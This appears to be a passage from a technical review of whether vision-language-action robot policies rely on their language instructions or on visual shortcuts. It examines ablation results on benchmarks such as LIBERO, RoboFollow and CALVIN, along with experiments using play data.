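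The kitchen is a different kind of misleading cue because the robot's actions did not produce it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works in every training scene but fails when someone moves the bowl.

Covering the dashboard solves the problem for the car, but a robot needs to see both its arm and the drawer. De Haan and colleagues discuss a more general solution, which is to intervene on a possible cause and watch what the expert does. Switching the brake light on and off would show that it has no effect on a human driver's braking. In a kitchen, the equivalent is to keep the scene fixed, change the instruction and record the operator's response. DROID's software did something close to this by drawing each task at random from a list for the scene.

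## Policies trained without instructions

Training the same model with and without instructions is a direct way to find out how much a dataset's instructions matter. Researchers call the version trained without them a vision-only policy. Lian and colleagues mask the instruction, while Chen and colleagues replace the language encoder with a learned constant.

### What the comparison can show

If the vision-only policy does as well as the standard one, the instruction was redundant for that training data and that test, but the standard policy may still use the instruction.

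A large gap in success rate between the standard policy and one trained without instructions can show that the standard policy uses the instruction. If images alone allow at most ten per cent success and the standard policy reaches 97 per cent, it must be using the instruction in those scenes. A small gap does not settle whether it does.

Lian and colleagues made three such comparisons and present them as evidence that standard VLAs often learn to act on the image alone. They used a VLA that connects Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, to an action expert.

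### RoboCasa

The first comparison used 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, in which a humanoid robot moves objects between containers and surfaces. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials and the standard policy in 47.8 per cent. Lian and colleagues attribute the small gap to the training and test scenes being very similar.

Each policy had 1,200 trials, 50 per task, and a gap of three points could plausibly arise by chance. But the differences on individual tasks were larger, and they went in both directions. The vision-only policy did better on ten tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on one. It put a bottle in a cabinet and closed the door in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent for the standard policy. It moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 26 per cent of trials, compared with the standard policy's 60 per cent.

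Fifty trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from most of these differences. But the vision-only policy did worse on all four tasks that started from a plate, with an average success rate of 42.0 per cent against 58.5 per cent for the policy given instructions, so the instruction may have been useful there. Both policies failed more than half the time overall. Frequently dropping or misplacing objects limits how much knowing the right task can raise a robot's success rate.

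### LIBERO

For the second comparison, Lian and colleagues trained one vision-only policy on all four LIBERO suites together and tested it 500 times on each.

| Suite | Ceiling without language | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Goal | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Long | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |

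The vision-only policy's 9.8 per cent success rate on Goal is almost exactly the ten per cent expected when ten tasks share a scene. It also suggests that the policy could still handle the objects. Ten per cent is the most it could be expected to score without instructions, so 9.8 per cent implies that it completed one of the ten tasks in roughly 98 per cent of trials, usually the wrong one. Chance could shift that estimate by ten points or more, but a policy that handled the objects badly would have scored well below ten per cent.

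The two tasks that share a scene can explain the gap on Long. If the vision-only policy failed one of them but otherwise matched the standard policy, its success rate would be about 83 per cent, compared with the standard policy's 92. Its actual rate was 86 per cent.

The result on Spatial is harder to explain, because each task has its own layout and the image is enough to identify the task. But the vision-only policy lost 7.6 points, more than chance variation in the trials would explain. The likely reason is that the layouts contain the same objects in different positions, so the network sometimes confuses them. An instruction can therefore help a particular network identify the task even when the image already contains enough information to do so.

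Results from Chen and colleagues support this explanation. Without instructions, the success rate of their much smaller policy, with 48.9 million parameters, fell from 95.8 to 9.2 per cent on Goal and by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. On every suite, the vision-only policy's success rate closely matched its task classifier's accuracy on the first image. On Goal, that accuracy was 8.6 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Most of the loss on the other suites therefore probably came from choosing the wrong task rather than poorer control of the arm.

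*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a third design, a 0.2-billion-parameter policy with no large language model. Removing the instructions cut its average success rate across the four suites from 97.6 to 68.5 per cent, with the largest drop on Goal. Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy averaged 71.4 per cent. Both figures are a little below the 75 per cent ceiling for a policy that ignores language. On Object, all three vision-only policies succeeded in more than 99 per cent of trials.

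Results from three models of very different sizes agree closely, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from LIBERO itself. A high score on Goal shows that a policy can tell the ten instructions apart.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the policy that received a learned code for each task instead of a sentence. It scored 97.2 per cent on Goal, compared with 98.2 per cent for the version with sentences, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 500 trials each. Unlike Long, where Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison, Goal requires some kind of label. But the policy need not understand the instructions, because an arbitrary code works about as well as a sentence.

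Xie and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the sentences helps, because the overall average is 97.6 per cent with sentences and 96.6 with codes. The gap is about as large as chance could produce, and most of it comes from Long. Even if the gap is real, a policy has little opportunity to benefit from meaning in LIBERO's standard tests, because they contain no new combinations of familiar words.

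### When instructions make no difference

RoboTwin 2.0, the benchmark for two-armed robots, produced the opposite result from Goal. Chen and colleagues' vision-only policy succeeded in 78.5 per cent of trials in the standard scenes, compared with 75.8 per cent for the version with instructions. In scenes with varied appearance, the figures were 76.1 and 73.4 per cent. The vision-only policy identified the task from the first image more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both settings.

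Each figure comes from 5,000 trials, so luck during testing is unlikely to explain the difference. But Chen and colleagues used a single random seed for training, and two training runs can differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to language. It is safer to conclude that instructions did not help on this benchmark than that they did harm.

### Real recordings, tested in a simulator

In their third comparison, the only one to use real demonstrations, Lian and colleagues trained the vision-only and standard policies on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the RT-1 dataset, and compared how well each predicted the recorded actions. The vision-only policy reached a loss of 0.13 and the standard policy 0.08. They call these losses comparable and conclude that the model can find visual shortcuts, such as lighting or background, even in varied real scenes.

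This reading is hard to accept, because 0.13 is more than 60 per cent higher than 0.08. The loss measures squared error as the network turns random noise into an action. Some of that error is unavoidable, since operators move differently in similar situations. Subtracting this part from both figures would make the relative gap larger. An average over whole demonstrations can also hide a much bigger difference in the first few movements, where the instruction is most useful.

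The lower loss is evidence that the standard policy used the instructions. If its action expert had learned to predict actions from visual cues alone, as *APT* implies it would, adding instructions should have barely changed the loss.

However, the policy may not have used the instructions in a way that would help a person direct it. These are training losses, and crowdworkers wrote thousands of different sentences for BridgeData. An unusual sentence can identify one particular recording, so a network could lower its loss by memorising which movement goes with which sentence. Comparing the two policies on held-out demonstrations would show how much of the advantage generalises.

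Lian and colleagues put more weight on how the policies performed when controlling a robot. They tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces real robot set-ups, on four tasks, including putting a carrot on a plate. The vision-only policy succeeded in almost no trials, while the standard policy had an average success rate of 55.2 per cent.

Their explanation is that the vision-only policy had learned clues that existed only in the training recordings. That is possible, but the difference in appearance between the simulated and real images could also explain the result. A vision-only policy has to use the images both to identify the task and to control the arm. The standard policy is told the task, so the change in appearance may affect it less.

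Alternatively, the recordings may never have given the vision-only policy a reliable way to choose a task. BridgeData V2 operators chose their own tasks, so they would not always have put the carrot on the plate when both were in view. In that case, the failure would show that the instructions were not redundant in the data, nearly the reverse of what Lian and colleagues conclude. Testing the vision-only policy in the original kitchens would help to separate these explanations, as would recording whether it completed some other sensible task or moved aimlessly.

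Whatever its cause, the gap of more than 50 points most naturally suggests that the standard policy relied heavily on its instructions. It does not support the claim that the policy ignored them. Giving the policy the wrong instruction in the same simulated scenes would test this directly.

This appears to be the only published comparison of its kind on BridgeData. Similar results are hard to find for DROID or for CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for following sequences of instructions. The evidence that images alone are enough therefore comes almost entirely from simulation.

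### Removing the instruction only during testing

Other researchers train a policy normally and then remove or replace the instruction when they test it. This shows how one trained model reacts to a missing or wrong instruction, whereas training without instructions shows how well a model can perform when it has to rely on the images. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports such tests for three VLAs trained on LIBERO: OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and its predecessor π0.

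| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only policy from Lian and colleagues | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed in testing | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5, instruction removed in testing | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0, instruction removed in testing | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT came close to the vision-only policy on every suite, but π0 did far worse. The images in the Object suite are enough for nearly perfect performance, so an unclear task cannot explain π0's 26.8 per cent there. Either π0 had come to depend on the instruction, or a blank instruction was so unfamiliar that it disrupted the policy.

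*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports similar results for OpenVLA-OFT with unreadable instructions: 10 per cent on Goal, 82 to 86 per cent on Spatial and 100 per cent on Object. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) conflicts with both, reporting that blank instructions significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on Long. It concludes that the model disregards language. But a policy with no information about the task cannot do well on Goal, so OpenVLA-OFT may have received that information in some other way.

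A policy can also succeed with an instruction that has nothing to do with the task. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), the VLA GR00T N1.7 had to pick up a tool and break blocks of ice. It succeeded in 77 per cent of trials with the proper instruction and 84 per cent with "The weather is nice today". Each training scene had only one task, so the policy could identify the task without the instruction.

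*When Vision Overrides Language* tested π0 in scenes based on LIBERO, with instructions that requested a different task from the one it had learned for the scene. π0 completed the learned task in 45.0 per cent of trials and the requested one in 9.6 per cent. With no instruction, it had averaged only 18.5 per cent on the ordinary tasks. The two tests use different sets of scenes, but the gap between 45.0 and 18.5 per cent suggests that the blank instruction partly disabled the policy, making it look more dependent on the meaning of language than it was.

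OpenVLA-OFT was more extreme. Given a contrary instruction, it touched the object from its original task in 83.6 per cent of trials and the requested object in 4.7 per cent. Yet on Goal, where the image does not identify the task, it succeeded in 97.9 per cent of trials with the correct instruction and 10 per cent without one. The model can therefore use instructions in a scene where training required them while ignoring them elsewhere.

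## Experiments that change which tasks share a scene

If a policy uses instructions only where training required them, changing which tasks share a scene should change its behaviour. Xing and colleagues, Hou and Zhao, and Guo and colleagues each tested this by altering the training data. Their results suggest that a policy can learn to use the instruction when several tasks share a scene, but may use it largely as a label for a memorised movement.

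### Tying the camera angle to the task

Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 data. The sub-datasets differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the error, so the group recreated the problem on a small scale in LIBERO.

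One experiment used the Spatial suite, where the robot always puts a bowl on a plate and the ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera angles. The test swapped the pairings, so that bowl positions from one sub-dataset appeared from the camera angles of the other. A policy that had learned to infer the bowl's position from the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

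The group trained Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; and π0, which had already been pretrained on large robot datasets. All three failed the swapped tests completely when each sub-dataset had little variety or the gap between the two was large. They began to succeed when the group widened the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. Adding bowl positions helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, possibly because it had no instruction to show which differences between images mattered.

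These results show the direction of each effect, but not how much variety a real dataset needs, because the group chose camera angles around the point where each policy switched from failure to success.

Raising the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten, one per task, reduced MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests to zero. Knowing the viewpoint leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the task when two viewpoints cover five tasks each, and none when each task has its own viewpoint.

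However, the LIBERO experiments are weak evidence about whether policies follow instructions. The group removed the second bowl from every scene, partly to accommodate Diffusion Policy, so the only bowl in view was always the right one. A policy could pass the swapped tests by finding the bowl, without using the instruction.

### Adding a third object

The group's real-robot experiment did require the instruction, because every demonstration had both a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations of the robot putting the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed 20 with the snack bag. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on these, then asked it for each bag while giving it the view from the camera that had filmed the other bag's demonstrations.

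They measured success and had people score videos of the trials. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly went for the bag associated with that camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous (for example, if it reached between the two bags), and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
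| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

A third task, putting paper in a basket, was added from both cameras, so neither camera's view determined the task. The demonstrations still showed the tissue bag being moved only from the left camera's view and the snack bag only from the right's. π0 could have fitted all the data with the rule "move the paper if asked, and otherwise move this camera's usual bag". It mostly followed the instruction instead, so adding one shared task improved its behaviour on the other two.

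The generated views came from ZeroNVS, a model that redraws an image from another angle. They gave the policy synthetic examples of the same combinations used in testing, but success was lower than with the third object. Flaws in the generated images or chance may explain the difference. The group ran ten trials per condition, which probably means 20 for each policy. That is enough to distinguish a success rate of 75 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but not from one of 55 per cent.

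In another experiment, the group collected demonstrations in which a banana always appeared with the left camera view and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the right camera view and a bare table. Each demonstration contained only one fruit. When both fruits were present during testing, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.8. The group then edited the training images, replacing each fruit with the other and adding the original elsewhere in the image as a distractor. This reduced the score to 0.25.

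The same technique reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.68 in SimplerEnv, using 242 recordings from simulated versions of the RT-1 and Bridge set-ups. This result is hard to interpret because the score would also be 0.68 if 64 per cent of trials changed from a clear shortcut to ambiguous behaviour and the robot never followed the instruction.

Xing and colleagues do not mention hiding from the scorers which policy they were watching, so expectations could have influenced the scores. The success rates for the third object and the generated views differ in the same direction as the scores, but the object-editing experiments have no success rates for comparison.

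### A visual cue that the policy did not learn

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an attempt to create a shortcut in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the image normally does not indicate the task. The researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image from the main camera, using a different colour for each task. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, OpenVLA-OFT trained on these images still followed the instruction in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8 per cent of trials.

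A perfect correlation between an image and a task does not guarantee a shortcut. According to the researchers, the pretrained model could already process language, so it reduced the training loss by using the instruction before it learned what the colours meant.

This may also explain why a policy is more likely to rely on camera angle as a cue than on a square. The square covered less than two per cent of the image and was useless for moving the arm. A change of camera angle alters where the gripper and every object appear, so a policy has to account for it anyway.

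The layouts of LIBERO's Object suite created a strong shortcut. When the instruction named a different object in view, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in at most one per cent of trials, compared with 97 per cent in the Goal suite. π0.5 succeeded in 28 per cent of trials in Object and 97 per cent in Goal. The suites also differ in their objects and movements, so shared scenes may not be the only reason for the gap.

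### New requests in old layouts

Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on the 59 additional tasks they had identified in LIBERO's existing layouts. It succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones, with 20 trials per task.

| Change to the instruction | Example | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | A ramekin instead of a bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
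| Destination | The stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two bowls | The bowl beside a different landmark | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The zero for destinations comes from 260 trials. Twelve of the 13 tasks use layouts from Spatial, where every original task ends with the bowl on the plate, so the policy did not need to attend to the destination in those layouts. It had probably been trained to put a bowl on the stove, which is one of the Goal tasks, but only in a different layout.

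Some of the other failures may have little to do with language. π0.5 succeeded in three of 160 trials when asked for the ramekin or the cookies instead of the bowl, but no Spatial task teaches the robot to pick up either one. Hou and Zhao checked that every new task was physically possible, but that doesn't show that π0.5 had learned the necessary movement. They also counted only completed tasks as successes, so reaching for the ramekin and dropping it scored the same as going for the bowl.

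The drawer results suggest that a new request worked best when it matched a task learned elsewhere. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials, the top one in six and the bottom one in none. In the goals listed by *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), only the Goal suite includes opening something. Opening the middle drawer is a complete task in that suite, and opening the top drawer is the first step of another, but no Goal task involves opening the bottom drawer.

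The other three policies, π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, completed 2.7 to 8.6 per cent of trials on the new tasks. But they also failed more than half of the trials on the original tasks, so their low scores partly reflect poor control of the arm.

### Training on the added tasks

Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned π0.5 on some of the new tasks using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. They produced the demonstrations with a program that steered the arm through preset points.

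| Tasks in training | Demonstrations | Success on the new tasks before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 300 | 0% | 28% |
| The same 5 new, 40 original | about 2,000 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | about 2,400 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 new, 40 original | 4,093 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90 per cent result shows that π0.5 could learn a new movement from scripted demonstrations. It does not test whether the model uses language, because a policy trained on one task does not need the instruction. Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the result to memorisation.

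They describe the fall from 28 to 4 per cent as dilution. Both policies trained for 200,000 steps, so with nearly seven times as many demonstrations in the mixture, each new task received about 15 per cent as much training. The added data also included the original task from every layout, which competed with the new task in that layout. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, but keeping training per new task constant would.

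Too little training does not explain the fall in success from 90 to 28 per cent. At eight examples per step, the policy trained on one task processed 160,000 examples in 20,000 steps. The policy trained on six tasks did much worse despite processing 1.6 million examples, or about 267,000 per task. The small samples, with nine successes in ten trials and 14 in 50, add some uncertainty, but chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

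Training on 16 new tasks made the policy worse at those tasks, and adding the original tasks to the training returned its performance to roughly the starting level. Hou and Zhao suggest that some new tasks resembled original ones, so the policy lost useful knowledge when it trained without the originals. Across all 59 new tasks, the two policies trained with the originals scored 22.8 and 20.4 per cent, close to the starting policy's 21.4 per cent. Their success on the original tasks fell from 93.8 per cent to 89.5 and 85.5 per cent.

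The paper concludes that current VLAs have a fundamental limitation in understanding diverse instructions. Its training runs support this only weakly, because a policy that fails most of the tasks it was trained on may simply have been trained badly. The same model succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on Goal's ten tasks, which all share a scene, and Guo and colleagues taught it 16 tasks in one scene with almost no errors.

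### Sixteen tasks in one scene

Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow, a benchmark whose four groups of tasks test spatial relations, object properties, routes and orientations, and simple logic. They fine-tuned nine policies on its 3,750 demonstrations, using several paraphrases of each instruction.

They then tested the policies in three unfamiliar situations. The first keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' positions, so "the block to the right of the red ball" is somewhere new. The second keeps the layout but recombines familiar words in the instruction, such as describing a block as "to the left of the red cylinder" when training never paired "left" with that cylinder. The third changes both. Every test requires a movement the policy has already practised.

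The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object or place, even if it then fails to complete the movement. These are the scores for π0.5:

| Task group | Trained instructions | New layout | Recombined instruction | Both changed | Trained layout, blank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% | 16.0% |
| Object properties | 100% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% | 16.6% |
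| Routes and orientations | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 6.4% |
| Simple logic | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% | 20.4% |

The difference in π0.5's success rate between the trained and blank instructions shows that it used language. With a blank instruction, it completed 6.3 per cent of the spatial-relation tasks, which matches the maximum success rate for a policy that ignores language when 16 tasks share a scene.

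Because the objects hardly moved during training, a policy could respond to "the block to the right of the red ball" with a memorised movement, which would lead to the wrong block once the balls swapped places. π0's results fit this explanation, as its intent score for spatial relations fell from 98.2 per cent to zero.

π0.5 did better than a policy that only recalled memorised movements would. It chose correctly about half the time in the unfamiliar spatial-relation tests, so it had probably learned some of what the individual words meant.

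Low scores for some of the other policies are harder to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT had intent scores below 30 per cent even on the trained instructions, so its failures elsewhere are weak evidence of poor generalisation. No policy completed more than about two per cent of the recombined route tasks, but this test may be flawed. One of the tasks replaces "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route only under a convention specific to the benchmark.

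Guo and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot, where π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough. All six successes came from requests for "the blue cube" or "the larger blue object". If the objects matched those in the simulation, both phrases referred to the same cube. In another trial the robot reached for the blue cube when asked for the red one, so a tendency to pick up the blue cube may explain some of the successes.

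Sharing a scene does not guarantee that a policy learns to tell the instructions apart. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy called VLA-Adapter was trained on six tasks with four objects in the same starting arrangement. It made the same movement whatever the instruction and failed every trial. Always completing the same task would have given a success rate of about 17 per cent, so VLA-Adapter may have averaged the movements for the different tasks. Its vision-language model stayed fixed during training, and a method that adapted how the policy used that model's output raised success to 50 per cent.

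### More wordings, more data and stronger models

Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of paraphrases for π0.5, using only the 16 object-property tasks. The standard setting had 50 demonstrations and three wordings per task.

| Training data per task | Trained instructions | New layout | Recombined instruction | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
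| 25 demonstrations | 88.4% | 69.8% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| One wording | 93.1% | 72.8% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Five wordings | 93.1% | 79.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |

Doubling the demonstrations raised every score by four to six points, so the gap between trained and recombined instructions hardly changed. Increasing the number of wordings from one to five left that gap at about 61 points, but raised the score from 41.5 to 53.0 per cent when both the layout and the instruction changed. Paraphrases may therefore help somewhat once a policy has to use the instruction, but this policy still did not recombine words reliably. Only one score is reported for each setting, so differences of a few points may not be repeatable.

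Far larger datasets do not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put five objects in every simulated scene and asked the robot to pick up one of them. SmolVLA succeeded in 90 per cent of trials when each object stayed within its own small region, but in only two per cent when objects could be anywhere on the table. In the harder case, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did not meaningfully improve SmolVLA's results and improved π0.5's only slightly. However, SmolVLA grasped any object at all in only 12 per cent of the harder trials, so it had trouble controlling the arm as well as choosing the target.

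Guo and colleagues also tested whether a better vision-language model would help. The model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 correctly answered three of 20 questions about the object-property scene, whereas Qwen3-VL got 19 right. Yet a policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of only 6.3 per cent in new layouts. Training it to answer questions about images at the same time did not raise that score, and neither did LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method for strengthening the link between instructions and actions.

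None of these Qwen3-VL policies scored above 69 per cent on the trained instructions, compared with 93.6 per cent for π0.5, so a stronger model might still help a policy that has learned its training tasks well. The results show that a model can understand a scene without the policy acting on that understanding. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Simple classifiers could identify the requested object from the policies' internal representations, even though the policies mostly picked up the object they associated with the scene.

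Another proposed remedy, classifier-free guidance, compares a policy's output with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. It reduced π0.5's intent score on trained instructions from 93.6 per cent to 55.9 per cent at a low strength and 43.6 per cent at a higher one. Guo and colleagues think the score fell because, without the instruction, π0.5 could only guess among 16 tasks, so the difference between the two outputs was mostly noise.

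They did not test recording the same tasks in many different layouts and keeping some layouts for testing, which would most directly prevent a policy from memorising positions. The third-object experiment gives some reason for optimism, because filming one task from both cameras improved π0's behaviour on two tasks that were each filmed from only one camera. Results from Emukpere and colleagues suggest that varying object positions freely can also make the movements much harder to learn, so such a test would need to measure the choice of object separately from the ability to pick it up.

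## Play data and other collection with many tasks per scene

Researchers can record many tasks in each scene from the start instead of repairing the dataset afterwards. Collecting play data is one way to do this with very little planning. A person operates the robot at one table for hours with no assigned task, so the recordings show the robot doing nearly everything it can do to the same drawer, door and blocks.

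### Turning play into training examples

For *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) built a simulated desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons that control lights. Operators used virtual reality to steer a robot arm at the desk for about seven hours, doing whatever they liked. In one stretch, an operator picked up the block, pushed the door aside with it, dropped it in the cabinet and then dropped it off the table.

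Nobody has to label these recordings. Software cuts them into windows of about a second and treats the last image of each window as the goal. The recorded actions are always a correct demonstration of how to reach that goal, because they led from the first image to the last. In the toy kitchen, a window that starts with the drawer closed and ends with it open would show a policy how to open the drawer, even if the operator was trying to do something else.

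The policy learns to predict each action from the current image and the goal image. Several movements can lead to the same goal, though, and a policy that averages them may carry out none of them. The paper's main method, Play-LMP, therefore gives the policy a third input, a short code z for the way the operator went about it. One network computes z from the whole window τ, and another has to guess it from the starting state s₀ and the goal g alone. Training minimises

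$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, z) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_0, g)\big)$$

where κ is the number of steps in the window. The first term is the usual behavioural-cloning penalty. The second, weighted by β, pulls the two networks' estimates of z together. During testing there is no finished window to examine, so the policy relies on the second network's guess.

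Training this way encourages a policy to use the goal, because the operator kept returning to the same desk with different intentions, so similar images led to different outcomes. But windows are sampled at random, and some start halfway through a pull on the drawer, when the image already shows what comes next. The goal matters most in windows that start between two activities, and random sampling does not favour those. *PLATO* (2022) describes an alternative that samples whole interactions with an object, so the examples vary in length.

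Lynch, Khansari and colleagues tested their policy on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer, rotating the block and pressing the green button. The policy received exact object positions instead of images and trained on at most three hours of play. It succeeded in 85.5 per cent of trials, while 18 policies each trained on 100 demonstrations of a single task averaged 70.3 per cent. Those demonstrations totalled an hour and a half, but the play-trained policy reached 71.8 per cent with only half an hour of play.

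The likely reason is that, in equal recording time, play passed through 4.2 times as many distinct configurations of the block, door, drawer and buttons as the demonstrations did. The comparison shows that undirected recordings can teach a robot useful movements, but it is not evidence about following instructions, because each of the 18 separate policies had only one task to perform.

### Attaching sentences to a small share of play

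*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) added language to the same seven hours of play data. Annotators watched windows of one or two seconds and wrote the instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. They labelled 10,000 of about ten million windows, or 0.1 per cent.

That percentage understates how much of the recording the labels covered. The windows overlap heavily, because a new one can start at every time step and have any of 17 lengths. Ten thousand clips of at least a second each add up to nearly three hours of video, so even with some overlap, the labels probably covered about a third of the recording.

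The training method, multicontext imitation learning (MCIL), uses separate encoders for goal images and sentences. Both produce the same kind of vector, which a single policy learns to act on. Each training step combines a batch of windows with image goals and a batch with sentences. The policy can therefore learn most of its movements from unlabelled play, while the labelled clips teach the sentence encoder to pick out goals the policy can already reach.

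These are the results for policies that worked from images:

| Training data | How testers specified the task | 18 single tasks | Chains of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 task demonstrations (1.5 hours) | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, cut to 1.5 hours | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Play, 7 hours | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Play, 7 hours | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Play, 7 hours, with a pretrained sentence encoder | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

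The chain scores probably include credit for partly completed chains, because a policy that completes a fifth of single tasks would be very unlikely to finish seven per cent of four-task chains.

Sentences worked as well as goal images, so the small set of labels was enough for these 18 tasks. The comparison between play and task demonstrations is harder to interpret, because the policy trained on only an hour and a half of play appears to have kept all 10,000 labelled clips, while the policy trained on demonstrations had 1,800 labelled demonstrations. Both datasets also contained many tasks at one desk, so scene–task correlation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lynch and Sermanet observed that policies trained on demonstrations handled transitions between tasks badly and did not recover from early mistakes, and play data includes both transitions and mistakes.

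One of their tests suggests that the policies could still partly infer the task from the starting state. They gave the policies instructions in 16 languages that share no vocabulary with the training sentences. The policy without a pretrained encoder received random vectors for the unfamiliar words, yet it succeeded in 27.9 per cent of trials. Guessing among 18 equally likely tasks would give less than six per cent. The state of the desk probably narrowed the choice, since "close the drawer" has to start with the drawer open and "knock over the block" with the block upright. With the pretrained encoder, which covers many languages, success rose to 56.0 per cent, so that policy was using the sentences too.

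### CALVIN

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of set-up into a public benchmark. Its simulated desk has a sliding door, a drawer, a light bulb with a switch, a green light with a button, and three coloured blocks. The desk has four versions, A to D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer and controls. Three untrained people produced about six hours of play data on each version, 24 hours in all. Their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects off the table.

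All 34 CALVIN tasks are possible at every version of the desk, so the tasks vary within the scene. When all three blocks are on the desk and the gripper is empty, an operator can usually choose among about 19 tasks: lifting each block, pushing or rotating it left or right, and changing the state of the door, the drawer and the two lights. If operators chose each one equally often, the uncertainty about the task would be log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits, a little more than RoboFollow's average.

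The wording is much less varied than the tasks. Software compares the simulator's state at the start and end of a window, identifies the task the operator completed, and attaches one of about 400 crowdsourced sentences. It skips windows in which nothing recognisable happens. There are about 20,000 labelled segments, so each sentence occurs about 50 times on average.

The main test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions, for example to turn on a light, open the drawer, push the blue block, pick it up and place it in the cabinet. The policy receives the next instruction only after completing the current one. The instructions are new wordings of the 34 tasks. Before each chain, the simulator moves the arm to a neutral position so that the policy cannot infer the first task from the arm's location.

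### When the arm's position reveals the task

That precaution mattered. The first baseline, an MCIL policy trained and tested on desk D, succeeded in 53.9 per cent of single-task trials but finished only 0.08 per cent of the five-task chains. Mees and colleagues noticed that its performance depended heavily on where the arm started, and suspected that the policy relied on the starting position instead of the instruction.

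Their results support the suspicion. The single-task trials began from the first state of a recorded demonstration, with the arm where the operator had left it, while the chains began with the arm in the neutral position. With one fixed camera, success fell from 53.9 per cent in single-task trials to 48.9 per cent on the first task of a chain. It fell from 51.8 to 34.4 per cent with a second camera on the gripper, and from 54.2 to 28.5 per cent with a touch sensor instead of the second camera. The mix of tasks differs between the two tests, so the starting position may not account for all of the difference.

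Play data can produce this shortcut even though the whole desk is always available. An operator who is about to open the drawer has usually moved the arm near the handle by the time a labelled window begins, so the arm's position indicates the task, though the furniture does not.

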